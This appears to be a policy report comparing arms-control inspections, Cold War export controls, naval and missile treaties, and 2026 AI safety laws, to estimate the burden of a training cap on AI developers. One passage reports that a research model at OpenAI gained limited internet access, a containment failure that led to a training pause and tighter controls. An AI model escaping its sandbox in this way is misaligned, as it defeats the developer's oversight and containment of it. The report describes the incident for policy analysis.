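The limits that protected industry also restricted what inspectors could find. Iraq had signed a standard agreement but still hid its weapons programme from them. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA's members negotiated a supplement called the Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997.

A country that accepts the protocol must declare much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask for access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of material. The country may use managed access to protect commercial secrets.

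This moved the burden towards companies and laboratories that had previously had little to do with inspectors. A workshop making precision tubes might now have to report its production, even if it held no plutonium. The protocol is voluntary, and many countries with large nuclear industries, including Germany and Japan, accepted it. By the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 countries without nuclear weapons had both a standard agreement and the protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the standard agreement.

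AI developers could reasonably expect something similar. An agreement might begin with light checks at declared data centres, but if inspectors then discovered even one secret project, inspections could extend to chip workshops and research groups. A company that judged the agreement by its first version would underestimate the eventual burden of inspection.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

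The treaty did not forbid the nuclear industry's main product. A reactor builder could sell as many power stations as it liked, so nearly all its treaty-related costs came from inspections rather than from the treaty's prohibitions. The good commercial record of inspected reactors is therefore weak evidence of what a cap on training would cost an AI developer.

Nuclear inspections also differed in that they fell mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, while an agreement between the United States and China would put inspectors in the leading developers' own data centres. Since both countries would be inspected, they would complain about competitors in countries that had not joined rather than about each other.

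Plutonium is also much easier to count than AI models or computing time. Nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium, and each kilogram that leaves one account should appear in another. Inspectors can track chips in a registry the same way, but people can copy models, and counting chips doesn't show whether they were used for a secret training run.

A kilogram of plutonium is about as dangerous as it was in 1970, so the IAEA has been able to use the same basic units for half a century. Compute thresholds go out of date much faster, so AI inspectors would have to keep revising what they count as a significant quantity.

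Nuclear procedures are slow by the standards of AI. Under the standard agreement, a plant has 30 days after the end of a month to report changes in its stock. War stopped all inspections in Iran in February 2026, and by early June the IAEA (2026) had resumed them only at the Bushehr power station. When inspectors return after such a gap, they can at least recount the uranium and use the accounts to work out how much, if any, is missing. In the same four months, the operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips could start and finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP, copy the model elsewhere and return the chips to their declared work.

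## Did earlier arms limits and export controls slow technology at home?

Chemical and nuclear inspectors mostly visited companies that could keep making their main products, but governments have also tried to limit technology itself. They capped the size of warships in 1922, abolished a class of missiles in 1987, stopped American nuclear tests in 1992 and spent decades restricting sales of fast computers. Engineers rarely stopped work because of these limits and usually moved to something the rules still allowed.

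### Warships after 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty bound the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Finke considers it relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had designed yet. Most of the limits applied to capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). According to the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), a capital ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty capped the total tonnage of replacement capital ships at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years. Smaller warships such as cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but each navy could build as many as it liked.

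Governments had to tell each other the tonnage, dimensions and construction dates of replacement ships, but nobody inspected them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why this was enough. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would notice. Leaving out the discount for future gains, their condition for an agreement without inspectors is

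value of the deal × [*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*)] ≥ *s* × gain from arming − cost of trying

Here *s* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds before the other side can react, and *d* is the chance that the other side spots an unfinished programme from outside. Suppose the cost of trying is negligible, and that for battleships *s* is 5% and *d* is 90%. The deal holds if it is worth at least 6% of what a cheater would gain. If *s* is 30% and *d* is 20%, which might describe military aircraft built in civilian factories, the deal has to be worth at least 68% of that gain. The powers discussed limits on air and land forces, but these would have required inspectors. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

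Spies could not detect small violations of the tonnage limits. Italy misstated the tonnage of its ships, according to Legion Magazine's *Weasel words, workarounds and loopholes*. The British Admiralty accepted the risk of small violations because it expected to notice any large ones.

Designers responded to the limits by saving weight. According to a report in Utah Digital Newspapers, American builders of the new 10,000-ton cruisers used aluminium, light metals and far more electric welding than before, and earned bonuses for each ton they saved. They were so afraid of exceeding the limit that the first eight ships were each about 1,000 tons under it. The navy could have used those 8,000 tons for armour. AI developers might also stay well below a compute threshold, in which case the limit would restrict them more than its terms require.

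The treaty also gave navies a reason to build aircraft carriers. Most of them had filled their battleship allowance but had hardly used their separate carrier allowance, which was 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain. Each country could also convert two capital ships it would otherwise have to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, as the United States did with the unfinished battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) argues that these clauses did much to encourage carrier construction and the later rise of the carrier in naval warfare.

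The treaty was intended to save money, but it started a new competition in cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. Navies had favoured light cruisers with 6-inch guns before the treaty, but afterwards they built up to the new maximum size because their rivals were doing the same. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) said that European navies' war experience had given them no reason to want such a ship, and that adjusting to it would be "long and expensive". *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) cites the historian Sadao Asada's finding that Japan led the world in designing these heavy cruisers and meant them as substitutes for battleships.

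American naval technology seems to have gained overall from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. In the book review *Agents of Innovation*, Pearlman (2010) accepts the historian John Kuehn's argument that the treaty froze battleship construction but still left the US Navy stronger by 1941. Because the treaty banned new fortifications on many Pacific islands, American planners had to work out how to fight far from their bases, and they developed longer-range submarines and carriers. But a 2010 history from the U.S. Naval Institute finds that the same treaty reinforced the conservatism of British admirals, and that Japan's navy became too preoccupied with ship ratios and one decisive battle. The limits alone therefore can't explain the American success.

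The treaty's effects are hard to separate from those of tight budgets. Hone and Mandeles (1987), in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, note that all three navies had to cope with spending cuts as well as treaties. Congress authorised eight large cruisers in the mid-1920s but at first paid for only two. Navies had also begun developing carriers before the conference met, so the treaty at most sped up a change already under way.

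Shipyards and armour makers had a harder time than naval designers. British companies closed yards and lost skilled workers during the long gap in battleship orders, and when Britain rearmed in the late 1930s it had to buy some of its armour plate from Czechoslovakia. The Depression and budget cuts also contributed, but a ten-year halt is long enough for an industry to lose skills it can't quickly rebuild.

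### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

After the 1963 test ban, the superpowers moved their testing underground. The United States carried out its last test of the Cold War era in September 1992. Congress then imposed a temporary halt, which President Clinton extended. Clinton signed a treaty against all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has not entered into force. The United States therefore stopped testing by its own decision, although Russia and France had already paused their own tests. Other countries could check the halt with seismometers, without visiting American laboratories.

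Weapons scientists now had to judge without test explosions whether ageing warheads would still work. The Department of Energy paid for stockpile stewardship, a programme of experiments and computer simulations. Its planners estimated that a realistic three-dimensional simulation would need about 100 trillion calculations a second, roughly a hundred times what the fastest computers of the mid-1990s could do. So the department ordered a series of machines from commercial manufacturers.

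Intel's ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, became the first computer to pass one trillion calculations a second in 1996. IBM's Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, was the first to pass one quadrillion in 2008. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, became the world's fastest computer in November 2024, at about 1.7 quintillion calculations a second, more than 1.5 million times the speed of ASCI Red. Manufacturers could use what they learned from building computers for the laboratories in computers for other customers.

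Stockpile stewardship cost taxpayers about $4.5 billion a year in the 1990s, so it is an example of a limit combined with a large subsidy. An AI agreement that stopped some kinds of training would redirect talent in the same way only if someone paid for the alternative, such as safety research.

The end of testing doesn't fully explain the supercomputers either. Weapons laboratories had been buying the fastest available machines since the 1950s, and ASCI Red used ordinary Intel processors, which were improving quickly anyway. Other motives could also produce record computers. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, built the Earth Simulator for climate and earthquake research. It was the world's fastest computer from 2002 to 2004 and was initially about five times faster than the best American weapons machine. The end of testing probably made the American orders larger and more urgent.

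Some weapons research did slow down. No wholly new warhead design has entered the American stockpile since testing stopped, though engineers have modified existing ones. The end of the Cold War also reduced the demand for new designs, so nobody can say how many the test ban prevented.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It is the closest precedent for permanent monitoring of a data centre. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where Soviet workers had assembled the banned SS-20 missile, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules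 company had made motors for the banned Pershing II.

American negotiators originally wanted inspections at any time and place. They dropped the idea after realising they could not accept it at their own plants. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* reported that Soviet visitors to aircraft plants had once worn shoes with sticky soles to pick up metal filings, which revealed what alloys the planes contained.

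The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that under the final treaty, inspectors had to stay outside the factory buildings and check what came out, day and night. They patrolled the fence and examined vehicles that could carry a missile stage. This protected Hercules's other work, which included motors for the MX and Trident 2, missiles the treaty allowed. At Votkinsk, the Americans used a scanner called CargoScan to image railcars. Coe and Vaynman describe the principle as a sensor that shows whether a missile is of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet officials objected to CargoScan at first, and the two sides had to change how it operated before it could be used.

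Hercules had to train all its employees and senior managers in the treaty and in security precautions. Preparing the plant took up a great deal of management time for nearly seven months and attracted officials, members of Congress and journalists, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If each of the company's roughly 4,000 employees in the area spent two hours in training, that would be 8,000 hours, or about four people's work for a year. The Soviet side had to pay for its inspectors' housing, a $1.6 million complex. The treaty also created some business for another American company, Hughes, which supplied technicians for Votkinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *25 Technicians ‘Willing to Sacrifice’ Will Go to the Soviet Union*.

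These costs look small for a large missile manufacturer, but nobody appears to have published the total cost of the disruption to Hercules. The treaty's effect on its sales is also hard to judge, because the plant had already stopped making Pershing motors in June 1987, six months before the treaty was signed and a year before it took effect. Its engineers could keep working on larger missiles, and both countries could still develop medium-range missiles for ships and aircraft. American missile orders fell in the 1990s much more because the Cold War ended than because of inspections in Utah.

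AI companies could take some encouragement from Magna, where foreign inspectors stayed for years beside a plant that was doing other secret work. But inspectors at a data centre would have to rely on network taps, because a model can leave through a cable, while a missile stage is several metres long and leaves by road or rail.

### Computer exports

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on technology sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed. Officials checked who the buyer was and what the machine was for, and sometimes followed up after delivery. CoCom closed in 1994, but the United States continued to restrict exports of fast computers.

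In the 1990s the US government measured computer speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The table shows the speed above which an American company needed a licence to sell a computer to civilian customers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India.

| Date of announcement | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
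| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. But the government left it unchanged for almost four years and then raised it five times in 30 months. Between increases, ordinary computers reached the threshold meant for supercomputers. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop, as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon.

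Congress had made the problem worse in 1997 by requiring a 180-day wait before a higher threshold could take effect. A manufacturer could design and launch a new model in little more time than that. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. A compute threshold in an AI treaty would probably take even longer to change, because every party would have to agree.

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many slower machines into a cluster. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded in 2000 that the controls were ineffective, partly because MTOPS no longer measured what a customer could achieve with a cluster. In 1998, however, it had criticised the government for raising the thresholds without properly studying what other countries could do with the computers.

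Chip designers responded to export limits much as cruiser designers had responded to the naval treaty. After the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia introduced the A800, a version of its A100 with a slower connection between chips that kept it just within the rules. A year later the government changed the rules to cover the A800. The original rules had led Nvidia's engineers to waste time making a product worse for one market, though the company kept its sales for that year.

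The controls did not visibly slow American computing as a whole, which advanced very quickly throughout the 1990s, though several supercomputer makers failed or lost their independence. Thinking Machines went bankrupt in 1994, and Silicon Graphics bought Cray Research in 1996. But military orders had fallen, and cheap processors were displacing the specialised ones these companies sold. Export controls may have made the companies' position worse but were not the main cause.

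### What happens when foreign suppliers can still sell?

*Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 study by the US National Academies, gives the best-known estimate of what the Cold War export controls cost. It estimated that they directly cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985, and about $17.1 billion in total once indirect effects on the rest of the economy were included. The direct cost was roughly 0.2% of the country's output, but it fell on a few high-technology industries.

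The study's breakdown shows where the direct losses occurred.

| Source of the loss | Billion dollars in 1985 |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to other Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to communist countries | 1.4 |
| Administrative costs for companies | 0.5 |
| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Licence applications refused | 0.5 |
| Lost profits on exports and foreign sales | 0.5 |

Almost two thirds of the loss was in trade with friendly countries, which the controls were not meant to prevent. Foreign customers often needed U.S. permission to resell an American product or one containing American parts. A West German machine maker could avoid this requirement by buying Japanese parts. In the study's survey of 170 companies, 52% reported losing sales mainly because of export controls, and 38% had customers who said they would prefer a supplier outside the United States.

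These figures probably show who lost sales more reliably than how much they lost. They relied heavily on reports from companies that wanted looser controls and could easily blame licensing for sales they would have lost on price. Workers who lost these jobs could also find others, so the 188,000 figure does not measure a permanent rise in unemployment. The General Accounting Office's 1998 review was more sceptical about later claims of foreign competition, finding that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated foreign sales of fast computers and mostly competed with each other.

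The National Academies' main concern is still convincing. Suppose an American company and a Japanese company each sell $100 million of computers a year to a country, and both spend 10% of their sales on research. If only the American company has to stop, its Japanese rival may take over all its sales. The American research budget would then fall by $10 million a year and the Japanese one would rise by $10 million, leaving a gap of $20 million. If both have to stop, each loses $10 million in research money and both countries may innovate less, but the American company's lost sales don't fund its rival's research.

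A promise by the other government is not enough to produce the second result. Japan was a member of CoCom when Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers, with computer controls supplied by a Norwegian company. American companies that had obeyed the same rules lost business to a supplier that had not, and many members of Congress were furious when the sale came to light in 1987. Verification of an AI agreement would have to protect honest developers from losing business to violators in the same way.

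Reciprocity also protects developers only from competitors in the countries it covers. A US-China agreement could keep American and Chinese developers level with each other while a company in a third country took customers from both. Restrictions on American chip sales to China have given Huawei a large protected market at home, though China's own efforts to rely less on foreign suppliers have also helped the company.

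### Did governments sign only the cheap agreements?

The arms control agreements that governments signed may not be representative of those they could have made. Vaynman counted about 225 such agreements since 1713 in *Enemies in Agreement*, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states. If governments sign mainly when a limit places little burden on them, even a complete history of signed agreements will understate how burdensome limits can be.

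Suppose governments consider ten agreements that would cost their industries 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% of sales, and sign only the three cheapest. The signed agreements cost an average of 2%, while the average for all ten is 5.5%. Someone who studied only the signed ones would underestimate the typical cost by almost two thirds.

Costlow argues from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. In 1919, Britain had told its armed forces to plan on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had concluded that his country had no chance of completing its planned battleship fleet and wanted an opportunity to scrap it. The other cases fit this argument reasonably well. Hercules was no longer making Pershing motors when the INF Treaty was signed, and by 1992 the United States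 had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, so it could give up testing with more data than any other country.

Costlow's argument can be taken too far. Katō and the British government were short of money partly because they were in an arms race, and neither could safely have stopped while the others kept building. The treaty may have allowed a cut that all of them wanted but none would have made alone. Vaynman also finds that governments are more likely to try an agreement when political change in a rival country makes its intentions uncertain, as Gorbachev's rise did in the 1980s. Some agreements may therefore be signed because the political moment is right, even if they cost industry a lot.

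Computer export controls are a useful contrast because the United States did not need its adversaries' consent to impose them, and did so despite objections from American companies. They are also the only one of the four cases with a large estimated commercial loss. Selection bias could explain this, but so could unshared controls being more expensive than shared ones. Four cases are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

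The effect of an AI limit on domestic innovation would depend largely on whether it restricted work that was already being scaled back. Battleships were becoming unaffordable in 1921, but AI developers are still expanding their data centres and expect their next models to be their most valuable products. A cap on training now would restrict work that companies badly want to do, so it could hold back innovation far more than the naval or missile limits did. The same cap would have a much smaller effect if rising costs or a serious accident had already slowed developers, and governments would probably find it easier to agree on then.

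## What do AI safety rules already in force show about the burden?

California, New York and the European Union have all adopted safety rules for frontier developers, and OpenAI twice paused some of its own work in 2026. These cases are the closest thing to direct evidence of how much safety commitments burden developers, because they involve the companies that an international agreement would cover. However, the rules mostly require companies to assess risks and report on them, so they resemble the lightest proposals for an agreement much more than a cap on training.

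### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). These developers must publish a report with each new or substantially changed model. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm.

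Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send California regular summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Developers don't need the state's permission to train or release a model.

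New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than it is now. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

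New York's RAISE Act still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write further rules, so the burden could grow without another vote.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require much that the leading companies had already promised to do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the US think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and commitments. It finds that modest bills resembling industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Legislators also removed compulsory outside evaluation from both laws before they were final, though Illinois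 kept it in a similar bill, SB 315.

As with arms control agreements, the rules that passed were the ones companies found easiest to accept, so a low burden under them is weak evidence that the rejected rules would have imposed a low burden too.

### The European Union

The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than California's. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The authorities can also designate smaller models. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model. They must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

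These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model, require changes or have the model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with $25 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $750 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission says that it prefers to begin with technical discussions and that most of the relevant companies have signed its code of practice.

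In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act, which contains these rules. The amendment postponed many duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, until 2027 and 2028. It did not postpone the duties for frontier developers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

In August the European Commission took its first regulatory step under the act, sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The EU's rules apply to anyone who sells a covered model in Europe, so a Chinese developer with European customers has the same duties as an American one. They don't apply to Chinese or American developers that sell only in their home markets.

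### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The United States has no comparable federal law. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with other members of both parties on July 23, 2026, would create one and override the state laws. Its duties increase with a company's size, as Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- All frontier developers would publish reports on their models and report serious incidents.
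- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would have to give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to unredacted records.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. No current American safety law for frontier models gives an official this much power over development. A company might accept that power in exchange for filing one national set of reports instead of several state ones. But it is not obvious that this would save money, because the bill adds audits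 that California and New York dropped.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as in committee in early September. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). A separate group of House members published an outline for different safety legislation in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

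| Rules | Who has the heaviest duties | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same revenue threshold | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Developers of models with systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
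| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Proposed |

### What do the rules cost?

There appears to be no official estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a frontier developer. The best-known official figures for the EU's AI Act come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment and cover high-risk systems, not frontier models. The Commission estimated that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical system worth €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500.

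Renda and colleagues' (2021) study for that assessment also estimated the cost of a quality management system, the internal procedures a company needs to show that it follows the rules. Setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. The higher figure is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning €500 million a year, but about 16% for one earning €2 million. This difference is a strong argument for exempting small companies, though a frontier developer's procedures would cost more than those of an ordinary software company.

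Industry groups and think tanks close to them have published much larger cost estimates. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with the technology policy think tank ITIF, put the AI Act's cost at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that the Center had misused their figures, partly by applying the cost of high-risk systems too widely.

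ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (Wooster, 2026) cites 590,000 hours that Meta's engineers spent complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, the equivalent of 355 people working for a year. The figure comes from CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. The act regulates competition between large online platforms, not AI safety. At an assumed $150 an hour, the work would have cost about $90 million, or around 0.05% of Meta's annual revenue. The time was still a real loss if the engineers would otherwise have improved Meta's products.

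As a rough illustration, if a developer needed 50 people to comply with SB 53 and each cost $500,000 a year, including legal help and computing for tests, it would spend $25 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold and 0.1% for one earning $25 billion. The law's additional cost would be lower, because most leading developers already employed people to test their models and write safety frameworks. Inspections by a foreign government would add to these domestic costs.

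Sales restrictions can cost a developer far more than paperwork does. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Such an order takes customers away immediately, and none of the state laws contains a similar restriction.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI also chose to pause some of its own work twice in 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models.

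After the pauses, OpenAI tightened its controls. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Models must pass a review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release. These controls may eventually burden OpenAI more than the pauses did, because they apply to every future model.

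Neither pause had an obvious effect on OpenAI's position. In November the company launched GPT-6.2 Sol, which matched the benchmark score of its earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Customers could keep using existing models during both pauses, so stopping training did not interrupt sales.

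That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show how much restraint sets a developer back. The pauses were short, and most of a developer's work takes months to reach customers. A launch schedule that outsiders never saw could easily have absorbed an 11-day delay, or the effect could show up in 2027. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have released, or when, if it had kept training, or whether it would have ranked first in the index instead of second.

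OpenAI also chose what to stop and when. The September pause followed a containment failure that the company would have had to fix anyway, so some of the lost time was due to the failure rather than the pause. An outside order might come at a much worse moment, such as the last week of a large training run. OpenAI also knew it could resume whenever it was satisfied, while a company under an agreement might have to wait for approval from two governments.

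The heads of several leading developers seem willing to go further. According to the Institute for Progress, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei are among those who have said they would support managing the pace of AI development. Their statements are some evidence that they don't expect a shared slowdown to ruin their companies, but they risk little by voicing support before anyone has set the terms.

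### What happens just below a size threshold?

Economists have studied older regulations for much longer, and some of these also apply only above a certain company size, as SB 53 does. In France, many labour rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) to measure how the prospect of regulation affects research.

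They compared French companies of different sizes, using patents as a measure of innovation. The share of companies that innovated fell sharply just below 50 employees. They then tested how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. Companies usually patented more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. This test makes the result more convincing because a French company can't control foreign demand.

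A simple example shows why this might happen. Suppose a company with 48 employees makes a profit of €1 million, and growing past 50 would cost it the equivalent of 2.5% of profit. A small improvement would raise profit by €50,000 and cost €30,000 to develop:

gain without the rules = 50,000 − 30,000 = €20,000

gain with the rules = 50,000 − 30,000 − 2.5% × 1,050,000 = −€6,250

The company gives up the improvement. But if an invention would double its profit, the rules would cost it only €50,000 of the extra €1 million, so it would still go ahead. Aghion and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the rules discourage minor innovations much more than radical ones.

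The 2.5% in the example is the study's estimate of the burden of the French rules, expressed as a tax on profit. In the study's economic model, rules this heavy reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. About four fifths of the loss comes from companies doing less research, and the rest from companies being the wrong size. The 5.4% depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the drop just below the threshold. The study covers labour rules, and it does not measure what workers gained from them.

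The French result probably overstates the danger for frontier AI. A French manufacturer growing by 3% a year can stay just under 50 employees for a long time at little cost. An AI company whose revenue is $450 million and doubles every year would pass $500 million in about two months, and could stay below that only by turning away customers. Very few companies are close to the AI thresholds at any time, while thousands of French companies are close to 50 employees.

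The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a more specific problem because its thresholds count AI development spending, which it defines to include security and evaluation as well as training. A company that had spent $990 million over three years could therefore cross the $1 billion threshold by testing its models more thoroughly. Congress could fix this by excluding safety work from the total.

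The bill would at least let officials raise the thresholds as technology changes, and it would require them to review the thresholds every two years. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, the same wait that caused trouble for American computer exporters in the 1990s. Officials could not lower the thresholds, so Congress would have to act if smaller training runs became dangerous.

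### When a rule applies to almost everyone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows what can happen without a high size threshold. It applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. Many studies estimate its effects by comparing changes in Europe with changes elsewhere:

estimated effect = change among affected companies − change among similar unaffected companies

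Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology companies in Europe and the United States. After GDPR took effect, European companies made 17.6% fewer deals a week relative to American ones and raised 39.6% less in the average deal. These figures cover only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law. A boom in American investment would also widen the gap.

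*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left because of GDPR, and the arrival of new ones fell by half. Many of the lost apps probably never had many users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which of them will succeed.

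*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect inside companies. It used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare European customers with similar American ones. The Europeans reduced their data storage by 26% and computing by 15%. Their behaviour was consistent with the law raising the cost of data by about 20%.

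Large companies coped with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, better than small ones. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2022) estimated that profits fell by 8% on average among companies exposed to the law. The fall was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while the largest ones were relatively unaffected. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and their use of outside services, such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer of these services for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, which made the market 17% more concentrated. Most of that change disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, where Google and Facebook were strong.

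The GDPR also gave people more control over their data, which these figures don't measure. Even so, the studies all show that a complicated rule is hardest on small companies when it applies to everyone. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act avoid most of this problem by not covering those companies. If governments lowered AI thresholds to cover smaller projects, the GDPR would become a much better guide to the consequences.

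### Can regulation prompt innovation?

In the 1990s the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules could lead companies to innovate, and that the savings would sometimes cover the cost of compliance. For example, a factory that had to reduce its waste might discover a cheaper process. Researchers now separate the "weak" claim, that regulation stimulates some innovation, from the "strong" claim, that companies end up more profitable or productive.

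The weak claim has reasonable support. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) studied American manufacturing industries over time. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10%, its research spending later rose by about 1.5%, but its patents didn't noticeably increase. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2011) surveyed about 4,200 plants in seven countries. Stricter policy was associated with more environmental research, but the plants did not become more profitable overall. The survey can't fully rule out that innovative plants were simply more aware of regulation.

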